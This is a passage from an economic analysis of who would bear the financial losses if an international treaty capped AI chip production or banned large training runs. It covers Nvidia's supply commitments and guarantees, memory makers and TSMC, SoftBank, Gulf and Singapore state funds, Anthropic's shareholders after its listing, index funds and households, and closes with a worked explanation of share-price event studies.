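| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Revenue in the quarter | Commitments divided by revenue |
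|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $68.1 billion | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

In one year Nvidia's revenue doubled and its supply commitments grew almost eightfold. The largest jump came between April and July, and Nvidia attributed it primarily to buying memory. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026), a Korean news agency report, attributes the July total mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three large memory makers. Memory probably explains much of the later rise to $390 billion as well, since it was still scarce and Nvidia was preparing for a much larger year.

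The commitments look very large next to what Nvidia now spends on the products it sells. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for those products, was 74.8% in the October quarter, so their cost was:

**$115.8 billion × (1 − 0.748) ≈ $29.2 billion**

At that rate, $390 billion would last more than three and a quarter years. But Nvidia expects to grow quickly, and it expects costs to take a larger share of revenue, with a gross margin of 71–72% in the current quarter. If revenue reached $740 billion next year at that margin, the products sold would cost Nvidia about $210 billion, and the commitments would cover less than two years. The commitments are a reasonable precaution if the forecasts are right, but they would far exceed what Nvidia needs if governments stopped the build-out.

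Most of the money is also due soon. Of the $279 billion that Nvidia had promised by July, $92 billion was due by January 2027, $87 billion in the following fiscal year, $88 billion in the year after that, and the remaining $12 billion later.

### The cancelled $100 order

Suppose a customer cancels a $100 order before Nvidia has bought the parts. At the latest margin, Nvidia loses about $75 of gross profit and saves the $25 it would have spent on making the product. If it has already promised the $25 to suppliers and has no other use for the parts, it loses the whole $100. (The earlier example of a chip that sells for $100 assumed a cost of $40, which is higher than Nvidia's actual cost.)

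| Cancelled $100 order | Nvidia's loss | Suppliers' lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia can cancel its purchases | $75 | $25 |
| Nvidia must pay for parts it cannot use | $100 | $0 |
| Nvidia must pay, but resells the parts for $10 | $90 | $0 directly |

Suppliers may lose something in the last row too, because Nvidia's surplus parts would compete with their own products.

These are losses before tax. Nvidia expects to pay 16–18% of its profit in tax this year, so $75 of lost gross profit would cost shareholders about $62 and governments about $13. If Nvidia loses the whole $100, governments bear about $17, provided Nvidia has other profits to deduct the loss from.

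### How far sales could fall

Nvidia's high margin protects it from a moderate fall in sales, even if it must pay for every part it has ordered. The table below covers the nine quarters from November 2026 to January 2029. It assumes 96% of the $390 billion falls due in that period, as in the July schedule, and operating expenses stay at $9.2 billion a quarter. It ignores tax, gives surplus parts no value, and assumes the parts on order are enough for everything Nvidia still sells.

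| Sales compared with the October quarter | Surplus if Nvidia can cancel parts it does not need | Surplus if it must pay for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $697 billion | $587 billion |
| Down by half | $307 billion | $65 billion |
| Down by nine tenths | −$5 billion | −$352 billion |

Even with unchanged sales, Nvidia would have about $110 billion of parts it didn't need, because it has ordered for growth. If it had to pay for everything, it would break even over the period if sales fell by about 56%, and would have to use its savings if they fell further. At the end of July it had $56.6 billion of cash and marketable debt securities, and customers owed it another $63.1 billion. Together these would cover about a third of the $352 billion shortfall in the bottom row, so suppliers would have to accept less than they were owed.

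Nvidia's sales could quite possibly fall by more than 56% under the MIRI agreement, which would let the two leading powers cap chip production at the level needed for replacement and modest expansion. An extrapolation from Epoch AI's figures suggests that the world had nearly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, and that chipmakers were selling about 8 million a quarter. If chips last three to six years, replacing them takes 7–13 million a year, or 20–40% of current sales. If Nvidia's sales fell in line with the industry's, such a cap would probably reduce them by 60–80%. The fall would probably be larger in the first two years, because most chips are so new that few would need replacing.

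The real outcome would be less extreme than the bottom row, since Nvidia would cut its expenses, resell some parts and renegotiate its contracts. It could also immediately stop its dividends and share buybacks, which totaled $28.1 billion in the October quarter. If treaty negotiations took a year, Nvidia would have time to save a lot of cash and stop signing new supply contracts.

The other rules would affect Nvidia mostly through future orders. Monitoring chips where they are would probably reduce orders, since customers could no longer train larger models. Relocation might bring in some sales of networking equipment. Destruction would not change Nvidia's past revenue, but a customer whose chips a government had destroyed might struggle to pay its most recent bill from Nvidia.

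### Guarantees and other support for customers

Nvidia helps some customers get buildings, power and credit, because many AI companies are growing faster than lenders will finance. This support would become expensive in the same circumstances that would reduce Nvidia's sales.

Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November. Subtracting the supply commitments leaves $150 billion. The comparable figure in July was about $143 billion, including $25 billion of promised investments in other companies and $8 billion of capital spending. The table lists most of the rest, and guarantees are additional.

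| Nvidia's promise | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Rent cloud computing for its own research | $29 billion | July 2026 |
| Lease data centres for its own use | $25 billion | July 2026 |
| Payments under agreements with AI cloud companies | $36 billion | July 2026 |
| Lease data centres that it expects to pass on to others | $20 billion | July 2026 |
| Guarantee customers' obligations | Up to $118 billion | October 2026 |

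The guarantees are the largest item. In July they covered up to $3.5 billion for the data-centre leases of certain AI cloud companies. In August Nvidia added up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that SB Energy is building and OpenAI will lease for 20 years, which brought the maximum to $108.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) gives a newer maximum of $118 billion. Up to $105 billion of that is still linked to OpenAI, so the increase came from other partners.

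The ceiling overstates what Nvidia would owe if a treaty took effect soon. The Ohio guarantee covers land, power and buildings, and takes effect in phases as data centres become ready for use. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. If states halted construction in 2027, most of the guarantee might never take effect. Nvidia would instead lose the sales it hoped to make there. It estimates that each generation of equipment for the campus could bring in $150–200 billion of revenue, worth about $110–150 billion of gross profit at the present margin.

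A rule that came after the campus opened would be worse. Nvidia would already have earned the profit on the first chips, but OpenAI might be unable to pay the rent just as Nvidia lost its next round of sales. Bankers call it wrong-way risk when a guarantor is weakest just as its guarantee is needed. Spread evenly over 20 years, $105 billion is a little over $5 billion a year. Nvidia now earns that much operating income in about a week, but would find it much harder to pay after losing most of its data-centre business.

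The yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt against default rose from $40,000 to $82,000 (40 to 82 basis points) on reports of the Ohio guarantee, according to Fortune (2026). Investors saw more risk, but the cost was still low, which suggests that they thought default unlikely.

Nvidia also supports neoclouds by promising to pay for a minimum part of a data centre's capacity. In an early agreement, announced in September 2025 with an initial value of $6.3 billion, Nvidia agreed to buy, until April 2032, capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to other customers. Nvidia could therefore bear part of CoreWeave's loss if those customers left after a training ban. The newer agreements also give Nvidia a share of what some AI cloud companies earn from their customers, so lower rents would reduce Nvidia's income.

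Kress told analysts in August that these investments in partners carried limited risk. She expected AI labs to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, and argued that if one partner changed its plans, others could use the equipment. That argument is persuasive if a single lab fails during a chip shortage, but much less so under a training ban, which would leave every lab with spare chips at once.

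Customers are also taking longer to pay. Unpaid bills rose from 45 days of sales in April to 60 in July, because Nvidia gave longer terms to certain customers with good credit ratings. The extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of credit. Most of that money is probably safe, since strong companies would still owe for chips they had received. But Nvidia could not count on having all of it immediately after a shock, and its shareholdings in AI labs would lose value at the same time.

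### The H20 restriction of April 2025

Nvidia has already lost a market to a government order. It had designed the H20, a data-centre chip, for China to comply with earlier American export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the chip there. Nvidia disclosed the order on 15 April and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion.

The charge was lower than expected, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia reused some materials. It covered inventory and purchases Nvidia had committed to make. Nvidia's comparative figures imply a gross margin of about 60.5% for the quarter to April 2025, which would have been around 71% without the charge. The margin recovered to 72.4% the next quarter.

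Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the order and said it was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Adding the $4.5 billion charge to this $10.5 billion of lost sales would count the cost of the chips twice, as in the $100 example. If all the written-down parts were for those sales, Nvidia lost about $6 billion of gross profit and $4.5 billion that it had spent or promised to spend. The cost would then be about 43% of the lost sales, compared with 25% in the example. The share may be higher because the H20 was less profitable than Nvidia's other chips, or because some of the parts were for later quarters.

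Nvidia's shares fell by about 7% on 16 April, cutting its market value by roughly $190 billion. The Nasdaq index fell by about 3% that day amid worries about tariffs, so perhaps $100 billion of Nvidia's fall was specific to the company. That was about ten times the sales lost in the first two quarters. Investors were presumably pricing in the chance of further restrictions and the lasting loss of a market that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, later valued at about $50 billion a year. The shares were back above their earlier price within about a month.

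The US government paid no compensation. It did not take Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia remained free to sell them elsewhere. American courts have also been reluctant to treat lost contracts as seized property. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing to a company that lost a profitable contract to buy steel when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output during the First World War. Nvidia could likewise go uncompensated if a treaty ended its customers' orders, unless governments chose to pay.

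Washington later relaxed the rule, but the sales did not return. In July 2025 it told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August it said it wanted 15% of the revenue from licensed sales. Meanwhile, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter discussed on its November 2025 call with analysts, according to VectorShift's summary of the call, because large expected orders did not arrive. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. Yet in the quarter to July 2026, shipments to China of chips from the H20 and H200's generation made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The company's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

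Nvidia reversed only $180 million, or 4%, of the original charge, after selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. A treaty could have a similarly lasting effect even if states later repealed it, because by then customers might have cancelled planned buildings and suppliers might have switched their factories to other products.

Nvidia coped easily with the loss of Chinese sales because other customers still wanted its chips. It could reuse materials, sell some H20s to another customer and use scarce factory capacity for newer products. Its revenue in the quarter to July 2025 was $46.7 billion, up from the previous quarter. Chinese chipmakers gained some of the business Nvidia lost.

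A global halt to the build-out would remove most of those outlets. The MIRI agreement would generally confine sales to member states, where every customer would face the same training ban. Nvidia might use surplus memory in other products or sell it to computer makers, but finished AI processors have few other uses. The possible loss is also much larger than the H20 charge, since Nvidia's current supply commitments are almost 90 times that amount.

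### TSMC and the memory makers

Any purchases Nvidia managed to cancel would become lost sales for its suppliers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's main processors and packages many of them with their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. All three companies also make ordinary memory for computers and phones.

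According to Nvidia's annual reports, some purchase agreements let it cancel or change its requirements before placing a firm order, though it may have to pay costs its supplier has already incurred. It may also have to place non-cancellable orders or pay deposits to secure scarce capacity. The $390 billion therefore probably includes both binding orders and commitments that Nvidia could reduce at some cost.

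A supplier that Nvidia has paid in advance is best protected, provided it can keep the money if it fails to deliver. A binding order for several years protects the supplier nearly as well while Nvidia can pay. If Nvidia can cancel an order by paying the costs to date, the supplier recovers the cost of parts already in production, but not the cost of a factory it built expecting later orders.

| Supplier | What it sells to Nvidia | Other demand for its factories | Likely protection |
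|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Processors and packaging | Chips for phones, computers and other devices | Good for firm orders in production, weaker for later years |
| SK Hynix | HBM and other memory | Ordinary memory | Long-term contracts, but heavy dependence on AI |
| Samsung | HBM and other memory | Ordinary memory, plus phones and other electronics | Long-term contracts and several other businesses |
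| Micron | HBM and other memory | Ordinary memory | Long-term contracts |

The memory makers probably have the best contracts. Nvidia's commitments grew by $160 billion between April and July, mainly because of memory. That is more than SK Hynix and Micron's combined 2025 revenue of about $105 billion, although memory has become more expensive since. The contracts also seem to run for years, since about $175 billion of the July commitments fall due in the two fiscal years after this one.

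In earlier downturns, however, buyers with long-term memory contracts often pushed suppliers into lower prices or smaller volumes, and suppliers agreed because they wanted to keep the customer. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in December 2025 that the multi-year contracts then under discussion contained specific commitments and were stronger than older ones, but they have not yet been through a downturn. Neither Nvidia nor its suppliers have published enough of the terms to show how much of the $390 billion is prepaid or cannot be cancelled.

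A ban on making AI chips might leave memory makers better protected than TSMC. As with Alphabet's supply agreements, Nvidia could probably refuse to pay for processors that TSMC could not lawfully deliver. Memory is a separate product with other uses. Unless the ban also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), SK Hynix could still deliver Nvidia's orders, and Nvidia might have to pay for them even without processors to attach the memory to. If production stayed legal and only demand fell, Nvidia's firm orders with TSMC would be as enforceable as those with the memory makers.

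TSMC's main protection is the breadth of its business. Its management said AI accelerators provided a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025. That share has very likely risen since, but it was far below the 93% of revenue that Nvidia got from data centres. TSMC's largest risk is its factories. It planned $52–56 billion of capital spending in 2026, and its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that January that he was nervous about investing so much. A halt would stop orders for Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators and Google's TPUs at the same time, and phone makers could not fill all of that capacity at today's prices.

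Memory makers can switch some production back to ordinary memory, at least before they stack the chips. But HBM uses roughly three times as much silicon as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage, according to Micron, so each factory line that switched would add a lot of ordinary memory to the market and lower prices for every customer. Even if Nvidia paid everything it owed, a memory maker could still lose heavily on its sales to computer and phone makers.

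Companies and households that buy computers would gain if memory prices fell. Nvidia reported that high memory prices had slowed consumer PC sales in the quarter to July. The buyers' gain would come from chipmakers' shareholders, so that part of the suppliers' loss would be a transfer and would not add to total losses.

If Nvidia's sales fell by 90% and its suppliers insisted on full payment, even the best contracts would have limited value, because suppliers would compete for Nvidia's remaining money with landlords, guaranteed customers and bondholders, who bought $25 billion of unsecured Nvidia notes in the July quarter alone. A supplier that had taken a large deposit would be much safer than one with only Nvidia's promise to pay.

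## Investors: SoftBank, state funds, venture funds and ordinary shareholders

Shareholders would bear most of the losses at Nvidia, Oracle and the other companies. Some of those shareholders are companies or funds, so a loss may pass through two or three more owners before it reaches a household or a government. Several of the largest investors also own data centres, or sell computing power to the labs whose shares they hold, so a single rule could cost them money both as investors and through those businesses.

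### SoftBank

SoftBank Group, a Japanese investment company, owns about 13% of OpenAI. 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026), a report on SoftBank's half-year results, puts the company's total investment in OpenAI at $64.6 billion, including a final payment of $10 billion in October. SoftBank valued its stake at $99.6 billion just before that payment, so the stake is now worth about $110 billion on its books, of which about $45 billion is paper profit. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI accounted for $42.1 billion of the roughly $46 billion that SoftBank's Vision Fund business gained on investments in the year to March.

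OpenAI is not listed, so SoftBank's stake has no stock market price. SoftBank values its 13% stake at $110 billion, which implies about $840 billion for the whole company, close to the price investors agreed in February 2026. It has not changed its valuation since March. If a training ban took effect, SoftBank's accounts might take months to show the loss, but its lenders could act before then.

SoftBank borrowed heavily to buy the stake. In March it arranged a temporary loan of up to $40 billion and used $30 billion of it. It repaid the $30 billion by mid-September, partly with an $11.9 billion term loan, a $7.4 billion deal that committed all its Intel shares to a future sale, and another $5 billion borrowed against its shares in the chip designer Arm. Its second Vision Fund also borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. SoftBank's finance costs for the half-year were about $5 billion,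 more than double those of a year earlier.

Lenders that hold shares as collateral can usually demand more collateral or early repayment if the share price falls. Arm earns part of its income from data-centre chips, so its shares would probably fall along with OpenAI's value. SoftBank might then have to sell other assets while their prices were also low.

SoftBank measures its risk by dividing its net debt by the value of its holdings. The ratio was 15.9% at the end of September. The company aims to keep it below 25% in normal times and sets an upper limit of 35% for emergencies. Given that ratio and its reported net asset value of ¥59.8 trillion (about $376 billion), SoftBank must have had holdings worth about $447 billion and net debt of about $71 billion. The first row below adds the October payment to both.

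| Event | Net debt as a share of holdings | Fall in net asset value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0% |
| OpenAI loses half its value | 20% | 15% |
| OpenAI becomes worthless | 23% | 29% |
| OpenAI loses half, other holdings lose 40% | 31% | 52% |
| OpenAI becomes worthless, other holdings lose half | 47% | 75% |

SoftBank could therefore lose its whole stake in OpenAI and stay within its normal limit. It would be in much more trouble if its other technology holdings lost value at the same time, which a global rule on AI chips would make fairly likely. Even without a treaty, SoftBank's net asset value fell by 17% between June and September, while its valuation of OpenAI did not change.

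SoftBank has already taken a smaller version of the loss it would face if data-centre construction halted. One subsidiary had paid suppliers $9.5 billion for equipment to generate electricity at American AI data centres. When the projects' requirements changed, it revised its purchasing plans, and SoftBank recorded a $3.7 billion loss. This included $2.85 billion in advance payments that suppliers would not refund, about 30% of what the subsidiary had paid. The suppliers agreed to discounts of up to $2.1 billion on later purchases, but those would be useless if construction stopped. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment. Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) reports that the shares fell by as much as 11% the next morning, before recovering to a 4% loss.

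On 30 September SoftBank completed its $3.1 billion purchase of DigitalBridge, an asset manager that specialises in data centres and telecom towers. SoftBank also backs SB Energy, which is developing the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease. A training ban would therefore reduce the value of SoftBank's shares in OpenAI and make OpenAI less able to pay SB Energy, though Nvidia has guaranteed part of OpenAI's obligations at the campus.

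### State funds of the Gulf and Singapore

Governments in the Gulf and Singapore own shares in several frontier labs through investment funds. GIC (2026), which manages Singapore's reserves, announced in February that it had led a funding round for Anthropic. In a second announcement, GIC (2026) said that in May it co-led the next round, whose other investors included Temasek, also owned by Singapore, and MGX, an AI investment company from Abu Dhabi.

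All four funds in the table have also invested in data centres, either directly or through companies they control. The funds and their partners announced these investments but rarely gave the size of each stake.

| Fund | Shares in frontier labs | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | An initial investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project; part of a group that agreed in 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion |
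| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | A joint venture with the data-centre company Equinix |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic and xAI | A $20 billion joint venture with the investment firm Brookfield, through its AI subsidiary Qai |
| Public Investment Fund (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now part of SpaceX, through its AI company Humain | Humain is building data centres in Saudi Arabia |

MGX has the clearest double exposure. If a training ban reduced OpenAI's income, MGX would lose as a shareholder, and lose again if OpenAI could not pay for space at Stargate. GIC's two investments are less closely linked, because many of Equinix's customers have nothing to do with frontier AI. Private investors can also be exposed twice. Blackstone and Brookfield both own data centres and bought Anthropic shares in the May round.

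A state investor differs from a private one because its government may be a party to the agreement. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could refuse to join and might keep inspectors out of the data centres on its territory for a while. But refusing would not protect MGX's shares in American labs, because the limits would still apply to those labs. Under the MIRI agreement, a country that stayed out normally could not buy new chips from members either. A government with large AI investments therefore has a reason to join and bargain over the terms, and might ask for compensation or a monitored facility at home.

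Compensation from its own government would not help a state fund's owners much. If Abu Dhabi bought chips from an Abu Dhabi fund, the loss would move from one public account to another, and the citizens who would have benefited from the money would still bear it. Singapore's government can spend up to half of the long-term return it expects on its reserves, including those GIC manages. Because that limit depends on expected returns over many years, a bad year for GIC would reduce public spending only gradually.

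### Venture funds and Anthropic's shareholder list

A venture fund buys shares in private companies with money from pension funds, university endowments, insurers and wealthy families. Its managers usually take an annual fee and a share of the profits, so these outside investors bear most of any loss. They typically commit their money for about ten years and cannot withdraw it after bad news.

The fund may be unable to sell either. Private companies often restrict transfers of their shares, and few buyers would want those shares just after a training ban. Between funding rounds, a fund may keep valuing its shares at the last round's price even when nobody would pay it. An endowment invested in the fund could then report a smaller loss than an investor in listed shares with the same exposure to AI, only because the fund's shares have no daily market price.

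Venture investors often have **preference rights**, which entitle them to be paid before ordinary shareholders. Suppose a fund pays $20 for 10% of a lab, with the right to get its $20 back first. If a buyer later pays $60 for the lab, the fund takes $20 instead of the $6 that a 10% share would bring, and the founders, employees and other ordinary shareholders divide the remaining $40. If the price is $15, the fund takes everything. When several rounds of investors have such rights, the contracts may put the newest investors first or rank them all equally.

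These rights help only when the company is sold or wound up, and they rank behind its debts. Investors also normally lose these rights when a company lists, because their preferred shares convert into ordinary ones. Anthropic's early investors are therefore in a weaker position in a bankruptcy than they would have been a few months ago, though they will find it easier to sell their shares.

Anthropic listed on 19 November with about 13.4 billion shares. The table combines the share counts from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) with the two largest stakes from Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026).

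| Holder | Shares | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.94 billion | 15% |
| Google | 1.77 billion | 13% |
| Other holders of nonvoting shares | 1.9 billion | 14% |
| Buyers in the public sale | 1.1 billion | 8% |
| Founders, employees, venture funds, state funds and others | 6.6 billion | 49% |

According to the Anthropic prospectus, strategic business partners are the main holders of nonvoting shares. Companies that mostly supply Anthropic or sell its products thus own about 42% of it. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share with no claim on profits. If the founders accepted a limit on training, the investors who bore most of the cost could do little to stop them.

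Most holders cannot sell yet, because agreements delay the sale of about 15.5 billion shares, including some that Anthropic has yet to issue to employees and noteholders. Up to 303 million can be sold from 15 December, and by early February the total that can trade should reach about 2.75 billion. Another 1.7 billion follow after Anthropic reports its annual results. If a treaty were announced before then, investors who bought in the public sale could sell at once, while many venture funds would have to keep their shares as the price fell.

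The share price is also a poor guide to what all the shares would sell for. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports a first trade at $111.50, compared with $83 in the public sale. The shares closed at $82.79 on 25 November and $111.78 on 2 December, according to *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (Lee, 2026). Trading in a small part of the company had raised its apparent value by more than a third in a week.

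An investor's loss on the money it put in would depend heavily on when it bought. The next table assumes that a training ban reduced Anthropic's value to about $500 billion, near the middle of the earlier estimate for a company with no growth and no unneeded compute contracts. That is about $28 a share after counting options and convertible notes. The first two valuations come from *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the costs per share are estimates that allow for the new shares Anthropic sold in later rounds.

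| When the investor bought | Company value at the time | Estimated cost per share | Gain or loss at $28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $13 | Roughly doubled |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $24 | About +15% |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $58 | About −50% |
| Public sale, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $83 | −66% |
| Stock market, 2 December 2026 | $2.0 trillion | $112 | −75% |

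Every investor in the table would lose three quarters of the 2 December value of their shares. But a venture fund that invested in 2025 could still make a profit, while a household that bought at the December price would lose most of what it invested. As early investors sell over the next year, more of the possible loss will fall on people who bought at recent prices.

### Corporate holders

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is larger than 15% if you count its convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share. An ownership cap currently limits conversion, but converting all the notes would give Amazon about 3.48 billion shares, or nearly 24% of the company.

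Amazon and Google would mostly lose profits they had never turned into cash. Lichtenberg puts Amazon's investment at about $18 billion and Google's at about $33 billion, including the shares Google bought alongside the public sale. Even at $28 a share, both stakes would be worth more than they cost.

The reported losses could still be huge, because companies include changes in the value of many shareholdings in their profit. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from marking up its holdings after a funding round. Over nine months, Amazon's gains on private investments reached $62.9 billion, mostly from Anthropic. Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake.

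The same accounting applies to losses. While Anthropic was private, its investors usually recorded a change in its value after a new funding round or a similar event. Now that its shares trade daily, a fall in their price will normally appear in investors' next quarterly results.

| If Anthropic's shares halve from $111.78 | Loss before tax | Where it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's existing shares | $108 billion | Profit |
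| Amazon's unconverted notes, valued as shares | $86 billion | Mostly outside profit, as a reduction in shareholders' equity |
| Google's shares | $99 billion | Profit |

Google's $99 billion would equal about two and a half quarters of Alphabet's operating income. No cash would leave the company, so a large reported loss would say little about whether Alphabet could pay its bills. (Anthropic's accounts can move the other way. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes $72.4 billion of its first-half loss to convertible notes and similar instruments that became more valuable as the company did. If Anthropic became less valuable, any such notes still outstanding would produce an accounting gain.)

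Amazon and Google also rent chips to Anthropic and take fees when customers buy Claude through their clouds. Those sales accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their large stakes in Anthropic would give them only a weak incentive to forgive some of its rent, unless it were about to fail. For each dollar of rent Amazon gave up, it would get back only 15 to 24 cents through its stake.

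Other suppliers combine their roles differently. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Broadcom accepts notes instead of cash as rent for its chips. The interest is added to the debt, so $100 of rent would grow to about $156 after five years. If Anthropic failed before then, Broadcom could lose rent for years when the chips had worked. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, so a ban that reduced sales might also cut off money Anthropic was counting on.

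Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the lab's restructuring in October 2025, though later funding rounds have reduced that share. Microsoft accounts for the stake by recording its portion of OpenAI's profits and losses. A lower valuation for OpenAI would therefore not directly reduce Microsoft's profit unless Microsoft decided the stake had permanently lost value. If a ban increased OpenAI's operating losses, Microsoft would record part of those losses.

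Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and it bought another $10 billion of Anthropic shares in November. These stakes are small compared with its income from chips.

### Index funds, pensions and households

An index fund buys every company in a share index, usually in proportion to the market value of the shares available to the public. At the end of 2025, Nvidia made up almost 8% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Together with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and Meta, it made up about 28%. The same six companies made up about 18% of the MSCI ACWI, an index that covers rich and emerging economies. Index weights change daily and these figures are almost a year old, but they give a rough idea of how exposed ordinary savers in index funds are to these companies.

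If those six companies lost 40% of their value and nothing else changed, $100 in an S&P 500 fund would fall by about $11, and $100 in a world fund by about $7. The real fall would probably be larger, because Oracle, the memory makers, power companies and builders would lose business too. A rule that only monitored chips where they already are might do much less damage.

Index investors would care less than SoftBank or Nvidia's suppliers about which company has to pay. If Microsoft cancels an order and Nvidia loses the profit, an investor who owns both companies shares in Nvidia's loss but also in Microsoft's savings. Many of these transfers between companies cancel out, but index investors would still bear losses from chips that sit idle and services that nobody can sell.

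Anthropic is still a small part of this exposure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected new rules for adding large listings to indices to take effect before Anthropic's shares began trading. But an index that counts only freely traded shares would give Anthropic a low weight at first. As the sales restrictions expire, that weight should rise, and index funds would have to buy more shares at the market price. Savers had some exposure before the listing because the fund managers Fidelity and T. Rowe Price took part in the May funding round.

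Who bears a pension's losses depends on the type of plan. In a defined-contribution plan, such as an American 401(k), the saver's account shrinks, which matters most to people close to retirement. In a defined-benefit plan, the employer has promised a fixed pension, so that company or government would have to cover any shortfall. Retired teachers, for example, might keep their full pensions while taxpayers or current staff paid more into the fund.

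The best-known estimate of what a stock-market crash would cost households comes from Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund. In *The Economist* in October 2025, Gopinath calculated that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion, or about 70% of US output in 2024. Investors abroad would lose more than $15 trillion. Gopinath also estimated that American consumption growth could fall by 3.5 percentage points, which would reduce economic growth by about two points even before companies cut investment.

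Gopinath assumed a crash across the whole stock market, in which American shares lost about half their value, and did not model a treaty. The six companies above were worth about $18 trillion at the end of 2025, so even if all of them lost half their value, the direct loss would be about $9 trillion, or a quarter of Gopinath's worldwide total. Losses would reach that total only if the fall spread to companies that have little to do with AI. That could happen if investors sold other shares to repay loans, or if a collapse in data-centre construction caused a recession.

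In January 2026 the IMF published a milder scenario, in which AI share prices fell moderately, credit became more expensive and technology companies invested less. It estimated that this would lower global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. That figure measures lost output, while Gopinath's main figure measures lost wealth, so the two are not directly comparable. The IMF also assumed that investors had become disappointed with AI, whereas a treaty could stop construction while demand for AI was still growing.

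Rich households would bear most of the losses. In 2025, the wealthiest tenth of American households owned about 87% of the shares and share funds held by households, and the poorer half owned about 1%, according to Federal Reserve figures. Roughly three in five families own some shares, often only through a retirement account. The poorer half would lose very little directly in a market crash, but would be more exposed to the job losses that might follow if richer households cut their spending.

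## How share prices moved on 14 September and 5 November 2026

Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so a harmful treaty would lower them as soon as it looked more likely, before it took effect. Price moves on two days in the autumn of 2026 give some idea of which companies investors think a slowdown would hurt. On 14 September, the first trading day after the heads of several frontier labs called for slower AI development, chipmakers fell and some hyperscalers rose. On 5 November, two days after American voters backed limits on data centres, nearly every company connected with AI fell.

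### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much of a share's move on a given day came from a particular piece of news. The researcher first uses several months of ordinary trading to measure how strongly the share moves with the wider market. Economists call this sensitivity beta (β). A share with a beta of 2 tends to fall by 2% when the market falls by 1%. Multiplying beta by the market's move on the day of the news gives the move that the market alone would predict. The rest is the abnormal return:

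**abnormal return = actual return − β × market return**

(The full version also subtracts the share's average daily drift, which is too small to matter over one day.)

On 14 September the S&P 500 fell by 0.48% and Nvidia by 3.4%. If Nvidia's beta is 2, a plausible round number, the market's fall accounts for about 1.0 percentage point of Nvidia's, and the abnormal return is −2.4%.

The researcher then must check whether a move of that size is unusual for the share. The usual threshold is about two standard deviations of the share's unexplained daily moves, which is a large move for chip shares because they are so volatile. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which follows 30 chip companies, fell by 5.9% on 14 September. Assuming a beta of 2, its abnormal return was −4.9%. Assuming also that its unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 3%, that is only 1.6 standard deviations.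 The index had fallen further on 23 June, by 7.9%, when investors were worried about debt-funded AI spending and interest rates, according to The Star's *Wall St falls on chip selloff, AI spending fears* (2026).

Even a very unusual share price move does not show what caused it. If two pieces of news arrive on the same day, the formula gives only their combined effect. Economists usually get around this by averaging over many companies that had the same kind of news on different dates, so that unrelated events roughly cancel out. There is no such average for a slowdown in AI.

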